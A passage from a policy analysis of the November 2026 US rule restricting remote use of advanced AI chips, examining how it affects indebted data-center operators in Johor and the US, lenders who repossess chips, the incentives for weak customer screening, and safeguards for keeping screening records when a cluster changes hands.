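Congress could give the controls a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-center company Introl, but the Senate does not seem to have passed it. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Both bills lapse if they haven't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though members can reintroduce them. There is clearly support for such controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the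 House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as closing a dangerous loophole (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

### Did the November rule take away neoclouds' customers?

The rule could push some data-center companies into distress by removing their Chinese customers. DayOne, a Singapore company that has borrowed heavily to build in Johor, is the clearest candidate. In the first half of 2026, it drew 69% of its revenue from one customer, which Reuters believes is TikTok's owner, ByteDance (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). In October it raised about $3.67 billion more for its Johor sites.

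If ByteDance gave up half the capacity it rents from DayOne, DayOne would lose about a third of its revenue. But the loss could be much smaller, because ByteDance is one of the companies most likely to benefit from the exemption for recommender systems. ByteDance has not disclosed how it divides its work between recommending videos and training AI models.

Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company that investors treat as a data-center stock, fell by as much as 19% on November 17 after the U.S. AI chip rule, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). 文思敏 (2026) reports in *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* that S&P expects lower rents, lost customers and extra capital spending to make it harder for operators to service their debts. In *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响*, 曾磊 (2026) expects lenders to reassess existing loans and perhaps demand more protective terms.

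Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Investors were already asking about financing and returns before the rule, as The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes. The rule could therefore reduce demand and tighten credit in Johor at the same time, even while customers elsewhere were short of chips.

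The rule's direct effect on American neoclouds looks small. CoreWeave's main customers are American, its bonds fell a month before the rule came out, and lenders still competed for its Dalton loan about two weeks after the rule took effect.

The rule probably hurt neoclouds more through lower rents. But the capacity that needed new tenants because of the rule was less than a tenth of the short-term supply that SemiAnalysis counted, so the rule can explain only a little of the fall in contract prices that November.

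The effect could still grow for two reasons. Existing services can continue until February. Chinese companies were also trying to secure overseas capacity before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters report cited by 황, so some of the demand in autumn 2026 may have been brought forward from 2027. If other customers were cutting back by then, owners would find the empty capacity much harder to fill.

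### Would a struggling neocloud check its customers less carefully?

The rule relies on data-center operators to turn away some of the customers whose payments they use to service their debts. An operator in financial distress has the most to lose by doing so.

The earlier example of an SPV that rents chips to startups shows how large the temptation could be. In the demand shock, SPV B had 10,000 idle chips and was about $143 million a year short of its debt payments. A customer renting about 8,200 of them at $2 an hour each would cover the gap. If the chips were H100s outside the United States and the customer had a Chinese parent, the deal would be more than ten times the license threshold. A manager who checked the customer's ownership closely could lose the deal and put the company into default.

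Fines may not be enough to prevent this, because shareholders who are about to lose everything in a default have little more to lose. According to 曾磊, a civil fine can reach $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Managers have more reason to be cautious, because willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Lenders do too, because BIS can cut a company off from controlled chips, which would reduce the value of their collateral.

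In a credit shock the temptation is weaker, because the chips are already rented to paying customers. Neglect is the more likely problem, because a company that stops hiring and loses staff may leave compliance jobs empty while it deals with its lenders.

Cutting compliance would save a large neocloud almost nothing. A team of 20 that costs $5 million a year costs about as much as half a day of CoreWeave's interest in the third quarter of 2026. In a company as small as Genesis Cloud, one full-time compliance officer would be about 4% of the staff. The smallest providers therefore have more reason to make this cut, and regulators know the least about them.

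No public case seems to show a neocloud relaxing its checks because it was running out of money. In banking, however, US prosecutors found that HSBC had badly understaffed its anti-money-laundering work between 2006 and 2010, and HSBC agreed in 2012 to pay $1.9 billion. If a profitable bank under close supervision did this, a neocloud with almost no supervision could too.

### What if lenders take the chips?

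A lender that sends repossessed chips out of the United States becomes an exporter and needs whatever license Nvidia or CoreWeave would have needed. It may need one even if the chips don't cross a border. Morrison Foerster points out that the November rule covers later changes of use by whoever has the chips, even if that company had no part in the original export. A bank that took over a cluster in Norway and rented it to a Chinese AI developer could therefore need a license.

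In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that selling advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent requires a license even if the buyer is outside China. Its guidance also allows "bona fide operators" of data centers to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips they already have. But the guidance does not define that term (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a bank that had hired another company to run a repossessed cluster could not be sure of qualifying.

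The old owner's export license would not solve the problem, because a company normally can't transfer its license without BIS's approval. US agencies are supposed to decide on applications within 90 days, though they can pause that period while they wait for information. At the rate of loss given earlier, servers worth $250 million would lose about $15 million in value over three months. The lender could avoid most of that loss by keeping the servers running for existing customers that don't need a license.

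Selling to China itself would be harder still. In January 2026 the US began considering individual applications to sell some older AI chips there, including the H200. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own remote users. Total shipments of each product to China and Macau must also stay below half of its shipments to US customers. Nvidia can plan its sales around that limit, but a bank selling used H200s might have to ask Nvidia how much of the limit was left.

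License requirements would also affect who bought the chips. If a neocloud failed in Johor, a Malaysian cloud company would need a license to take over its advanced chips, while Microsoft or Google could use the exemption for American companies. The Malaysian company might offer more and still lose, because the lender would prefer a sale that could close immediately. The rule could add to the concentration described earlier, though only in the five countries it covers.

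### Would it be better to rely on a few large clouds?

Supervising five hyperscalers is easier than supervising hundreds of GPU clouds. Each hyperscaler sees more of a customer's total use, has lawyers and security staff, and is unlikely to go out of business and lose its records. It also doesn't need to accept questionable customers to meet its debt payments.

A hyperscaler that screens AI developers is often screening its rivals. Screening would give it a reason to ask about their plans and an excuse to delay their orders. Governments could reduce both problems by requiring a separate screening team, forbidding it to share information with the rest of the company, and giving rejected customers a right to appeal.

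Customer screening raises privacy problems at any provider, but a company that also runs email, advertising or office software can combine screening records with much more information about the same people. The approach in *Governing Through the Cloud* would reduce this risk because it relies on how much compute a customer uses and roughly what kind of work the customer runs. Proof of ownership is more sensitive because it includes the names and identity documents of private individuals, some of whom live in countries with strict limits on sending such data abroad.

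If a basic screening program costs $1 million a year, only very small clouds would struggle to pay for it. Spread over CoreWeave's roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents, the cost is a little over a dollar per chip per year. For a cloud with 5,000 chips, it is about 2 cents per chip-hour, or less than 1% of a $2.50 hourly rent. For one with 500 chips, it is 23 cents per chip-hour, but a cloud with only 500 H100s could not reach the November threshold unless it was linked to other data centers. A screening law with a similar threshold would therefore exempt most of these very small clouds, but a law that covered every customer of every cloud would include them.

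The government also depends on the companies it would be supervising. In 2022 the US Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Cutting one of them off from new chips for poor screening would hurt the government. In HSBC's case, prosecutors settled instead of seeking a conviction, after officials worried about the effect on the financial system. A regulator can close a small neocloud much more easily, and the threat of closure is part of what gets companies to follow the rules.

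A mixed market would avoid some of these problems. Several independent clouds could screen customers to a common standard, with the government checking their work. Neoclouds would need enough money to do this, which is more likely if failed companies reorganize with less debt instead of struggling on for years.

### What should survive a handover?

When a cluster changes hands, the new owner may not receive records of who has been using the chips. If a neocloud's parent company keeps the customer files, lenders that take over an SPV will get its chips and contracts without those records. Export rules already require companies to keep relevant records for five years, but this does little to preserve them once the company has closed and nobody is paying for storage.

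No published proposal seems to deal with customer screening in a neocloud bankruptcy. These safeguards are inferred from the problems above:

| What to preserve | What could go wrong | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Records of customers, owners and compute use | The old operator closes or deletes them | An independent custodian keeps a copy for five years |
| Export licenses and their conditions | The license names the old owner | The buyer applies to BIS before the sale closes |
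| Limits on what customers may do | They disappear when a contract is rejected or replaced | The court's sale order requires the same limits in new contracts |
| The location of each chip | Lenders sell the servers in many small lots | Seller and buyer sign a list of serial numbers |
| Unfinished checks and reports | The staff handling them leave | One named person stays responsible until the buyer takes over |

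The buyer should screen the customers again, since it can't be sure that a company in distress screened them properly, but it should keep serving them in the meantime. A startup with nothing to hide might need a month to produce ownership documents, and a sudden interruption could hurt it more than the default had. The buyer could start with customers above the license threshold and leave the smallest until last.

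Bidders need some information about a cluster's customers to value it, and some bidders will be those customers' competitors. A hyperscaler could enter an auction, study a rival developer's contracts and usage, and then decide not to buy. The court could show bidders only totals and contract terms, and release the screening files only to the winner's compliance staff.

None of this would cost much. Keeping three people for six months might cost $300,000, and a $250 million cluster loses that much value in about two days. Getting someone to pay would be harder. Lenders could use the original loan agreement to require the neocloud to set the money aside while it still has some. They have good reason to, because buyers will pay less for a cluster if they can't tell who has been using it.
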